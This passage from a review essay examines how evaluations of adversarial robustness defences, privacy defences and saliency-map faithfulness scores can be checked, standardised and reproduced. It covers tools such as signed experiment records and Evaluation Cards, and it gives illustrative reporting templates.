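Each item on Carlini and colleagues' list comes from real evaluations whose flaws it would have revealed, which is reasonable evidence that the list is useful. They still describe the items as "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could pass them all, and some of the strongest defences, including that of Mądry and colleagues, do not. Carlini and colleagues also recommend releasing a one-line script that runs the complete defence on a single image, because evaluation code written for speed is often hard for outsiders to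 follow.

Artifact review mainly addresses code that does not run, but review committees at security conferences made no significant difference to how much code was available or worked. Keita and Homan point out that review is optional and usually happens after a paper has been accepted. The most common badges certify that the code is complete and runs, not that it produced the paper's numbers. In 2023, a panel of systems researchers agreed that reusable code was the more important goal.

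Conferences could require authors to release their code. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that the database conference VLDB does so, while NeurIPS, ICLR and CVPR only encourage it. They found that papers with public code had more than twice as many citations on average, although better or better-funded papers may be more likely to have code. Only 40% to 50% of papers at the major conferences have public code, so the prospect of more citations has not been enough so far.

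### Checking results without repeating the experiment

Some authors cannot release their code or data for legal or commercial reasons. For these cases, Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that reviewers verify the results instead of reproducing them. At the first level, a reviewer checks the experiment's logs against the paper. At the second level, authors also submit the model's outputs and the script that scores them, and a reviewer runs the script and compares the score with the one reported in the paper. The conference then publishes a rating next to the paper, such as "consistent" or "inconclusive".

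In a trial with five experienced reviewers, a short script took about five minutes to review and a long one took 45 minutes to an hour. This suggests the workload is manageable, but the trial did not measure how many errors reviewers would catch.

The proposal suits some results better than others. A reviewer could check a localisation score in minutes, because it needs only the saved maps and the annotations. A deletion score requires running the network on every partly erased image. Robust accuracy falls in between, because the reviewer needs the network but can test the saved adversarial images instead of repeating the slow search for them.

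Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that authors could forge the output files. A more common problem is that genuine files can come from a weak attack. For example, no check of the files would have revealed SABRE's unnecessary BPDA.

Keita and Homan want stronger proof that a reported number came from a real run. They call this property experiment nonrepudiation, which means that authors cannot later alter or deny the record of what their code produced. Their tool, K-Veritas, works as follows:

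1. The author adds a short prefix to the command that starts the experiment.
2. The tool records the source code, the printed output, and the activity of the processor and graphics card.
3. It condenses the record into a 64-character code, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the record.
4. An independent service signs the hash with a key that the author never holds. The service does not receive the data or the results.
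5. Anyone can use the service's public key to check that the record is unaltered.

Keita and Homan express the guarantee as a limit on the chance that a false record passes:

Pr[ Verify(R\*, σ\*) = 1 and R\* ≠ R ] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash

R is the true record, R\* is a false one, and σ\* is the signature presented with R\*. The two terms on the right are the chances of forging a signature and of finding two records with the same hash. Both are practically zero. The guarantee does not cover someone who alters the operating system so that the tool receives false information. Authors can also run experiments without the tool and then use it to record only the best run, although the tool counts any failed and interrupted runs that it observes.

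A signed record could have settled part of the SABRE dispute, because it would have identified the code behind the published accuracy. But it would also have certified the flawed evaluation as a real run. Keita and Homan say that a signed result can come from a poorly designed experiment.

They estimate that conferences would need three to eight years to make such records compulsory. The tool has a public registry, but no trial has yet tested whether it reduces errors. When re-tests have found the cause of a failure in saliency or robustness research, it has usually been an accidental mistake, so protection against fabrication is probably not the most urgent need.

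### Evaluation Cards

A missing setting is easier to notice when every result is reported with the same fields. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines public records of AI evaluations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, in a common format. Its site shows what is missing from each record and whether an independent group has reported the same result.

Of 50,461 records, each for one model on one metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% of records and the temperature from 93.9%. Both settings can change the measured success rate of a jailbreak. The count was lenient, because it did not treat random seeds or hardware as basic settings.

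Developers' own reports were less complete than those of outside groups. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outside records contained 16.6% of them on average. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of all pairs. In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold.

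These figures cover general AI benchmarks and include no separate rate for saliency maps or attacks on images. Reuel and colleagues also gathered many records from leaderboards and automatic converters, so some of the missing settings may appear in the original papers. A card shows what information is missing but doesn't supply it, and a test can be faulty even if its card is complete.

### When methods become fitted to the test

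The main objection to standard tests is that researchers start to develop methods that do well on the test without being better in general. This can happen without dishonesty. If a hundred groups try new ideas and publish those that score well against the same attack, some published ideas will just happen to block that attack.

Attacks can also become overfitted to the network they are tested on. Researchers have tried so many attacks on the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues that, by 2021, the best one lowered its accuracy by only 0.03 points more than the second best. Croce and colleagues warn that some attacks may suit this network particularly well, so they recommend testing new ones on many networks.

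An October 2026 study of privacy defences shows how much a fixed test can miss. In a model inversion attack, someone with full access to a face-recognition network uses an image generator to reconstruct the faces of people in its training data. Researchers measure leakage as the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier, the evaluator, recognises as the right person. They usually run one attack with its published settings, even against defences that change the gradients it relies on.

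In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) kept the trained networks and the image generator fixed. They replaced the attack's loss with one of two alternatives and increased the attack's learning rate, which controls the size of each step, tenfold. The table shows the leakage for some of the networks on FaceScrub, a dataset of celebrity photographs.

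| Defence | Usual attack | Strongest of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| None | 82.3% | 96.9% |

The network with NegLS seemed to leak about an eighth as much as the undefended one under the usual attack, but it leaked about 70% as much under the strongest attack. Across the defences and ordinary training methods in the study, leakage on FaceScrub was 1.16 to 6.59 times as high as measured with the usual attack. The only exception was a network that the researchers had deliberately made less robust to study the link between privacy and robustness. The increase also depends on the data. On a second set of faces, NegLS's leakage rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

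Changing the evaluator reversed the two networks' ranking on leakage, even though the reconstructed images were the same. With the usual evaluator, leakage was 82.3% for the undefended network and 43.0% for one trained on adversarial examples. With an evaluator that had itself been adversarially trained, it was 46.3% and 90.1%. Smith and colleagues do not treat either evaluator as correct.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the defences' privacy claims were overfitted to the usual test. Their results show that much of the apparent privacy depended on the attack's settings, but they don't show whether the developers had tuned their defences to that test. Smith and colleagues also used generic new attacks on every network, so an attack designed for one defence might reveal even more leakage.

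A standard evaluation can also test the wrong thing. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even a simple detector recognises nearly all of the altered images. This is a fair reason to study other budgets, but the detection rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because AutoAttack does not try to avoid detection and a real attacker who knew about the detector would.

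The best reply to the overfitting objection is to use a fixed test such as AutoAttack to compare defences and an adaptive test to support the claim that a defence is robust. The fixed test allows comparison because every defence faces the same attack. The adaptive test is designed to expose weaknesses in a particular defence that the fixed test would miss. If one defence scores 48% under AutoAttack and another scores 40% under a tailored attack, the second isn't necessarily less robust, because the attack on it may have been stronger.

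Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, so no benchmark can fully include them. Developers should run these attacks first, but most of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had already passed their developers' own adaptive tests. Outside testers are therefore necessary, but there are few of them. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones. RobustBench at least makes outside results visible by giving them a column.

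The same division makes sense for saliency maps. An agreed fill value and removal order would make papers comparable, and tests with other fills and orders would support the claim that the maps are faithful.

### A record for a faithfulness score

The record below is for a deletion AUC, and all its values are illustrative. The settings are listed roughly from the largest known effect to the smallest. No single study has varied all of them, so the order is partly a judgement.

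| Field | Illustrative value | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Metric, program and version | Deletion AUC, calculated with pixel flipping in Quantus 0.5.3; all settings in an attached file | Le and colleagues found infidelity scores that differed about 20,000-fold between programs |
| Removal order | Most relevant first, by signed score | Gradient × input went from best to worst when Tomsett and colleagues reversed the order |
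| Fill value | Average colour of the dataset, then random colours | Changing the fill changed which method ranked first on CIFAR-10 |
| Pixels per step and stopping point | 224 single pixels per step, until none remain | Occlusion ranked 16th with pixels and 3rd with patches, but the fill also differed |
| Saliency method and settings | Integrated gradients of the logit; black reference; 100 points; signed sum over colours | A different reference lowered SAMP's insertion score from 1.130 to 0.681 |
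| Trained weights | ResNet-50, file hash beginning 9c41e7 | Maps from retrained networks varied more than they agreed; the effect on scores is unknown |
| Output tracked | Probability of the predicted class | Scores based on logits can be negative |
| Images | 2,000 ImageNet validation images, listed by file name | Scores on CIFAR-10 varied with the class of the image |
| Input scaling | 0 to 1, then standardised with the listed means and deviations | Scaling changed some maps; the effect on scores is unknown |
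| Random seeds | 0, 1 and 2 | RISE's deletion score had a standard deviation of 0.0025 over three runs |
| Result and files | 0.142 with the average colour, 0.171 with random colours; maps and per-image scores released | Not a setting |

### A record for a robust accuracy

The next record, for a CIFAR-10 network with a smoothing filter in front of it, also has illustrative values and follows the same ordering rule.

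| Field | Illustrative value | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Norm, budget and pixel scale | ℓ∞, 8/255, on pixels from 0 to 1 before standardisation; clipped to that range | The budget can move accuracy from its normal level to zero |
| Attack adapted to the defence | PGD through the whole defence, including the filter's true gradient | The third version of SABRE fell from an apparent 90% to 0% |
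| Attack program and version | AutoAttack, standard version, commit 3f8b2d; own PGD script, release 1.1; 100 images per batch | One library's attack would have left an undefended network at 94.8% |
| Loss | Cross-entropy and DLR in AutoAttack; difference between logits in PGD | Croce and Hein measured 89.5% with one loss and 0.0% with another on the same network |
| Network mode | Evaluation mode during the attack and the test | Correcting the mode and adding steps lowered one defence from 60.15% to about 1% |
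| Steps and step size | 200 PGD steps of 1/255; doubling the steps lowers accuracy by 0.1 points | One defence fell from 48% to 10%, but the effect is usually below one point |
| Trained weights | WideResNet-28-10, file hash beginning 51ad08 | Weight decay during training changed robust accuracy by more than seven points |
| Images and denominator | All 10,000 test images; errors on unaltered images count as failures; 85.2% accuracy without an attack | A sample of 1,000 images has a margin of error of about three points |
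| Starting points and seeds | Five random starts for PGD, seeds 0 to 4 | Going from 5 to 20 restarts lowered one score by about 0.2 points |
| Result and files | AutoAttack 51.3%, PGD 50.6%, both combined image by image 49.9%; altered images and outcomes released | Not a setting |

### What to do with an incomplete script

A reader who has a script but not the full protocol can still find out how much the missing settings matter.

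1. Run the script with the authors' defaults and their trained weights. Check the accuracy on unaltered images first, to catch wrong input scaling.
2. List the settings that neither the paper nor the script makes clear. Choose two or three reasonable values for each before looking at any results, so that the outcome cannot influence the choice.
3. Change one setting at a time, starting with those near the top of the relevant record. With five settings and three values each, this takes 11 runs, whereas trying every combination would take 243.
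4. Combine the changes that mattered. Some settings have an effect only together. Extra attack steps do nothing while the gradient is zero, for instance, but they may help once a different loss restores it.
5. Report the range next to the published number, and state which settings produced each end.

For robust accuracy, only some of the settings belong in a range. The norm, the budget, the pixel scale and the choice of images determine what the number means, so a reader who does not know them has to report a result for each plausible reading. The loss, steps and restarts only determine how hard the attack searches. An adversarial example within the budget is valid whichever setting found it, so the reader should combine these runs image by image and keep the lowest accuracy. (A randomised defence needs repeated tests of each altered image.)

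Suppose a paper reports 54% robust accuracy at "ε = 8/255" and the default script gives 53.8%. A different loss and more steps lower the figure to 50.6%, while applying ε to standardised inputs instead of pixels raises it to 73%. A fair report would say "at most 50.6% if ε refers to pixels, and at most 73% if it refers to standardised inputs" rather than give an average, which would describe neither case.

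Faithfulness scores have no such lower limit, because two fill values can be equally defensible. The range should therefore cover all the reasonable choices, and the reader should check whether the methods rank the same way under all of them. If one method scores 0.14 and another 0.16 with the average colour, but 0.19 and 0.17 with random colours, these scores do not show that either is more faithful. A published number inside the range is consistent with the paper's description, though the authors may have used different settings. A number outside the range means that something is still missing from the list or that one of the two evaluations contains an error, and the next step is to ask the authors for their configuration and raw outputs.
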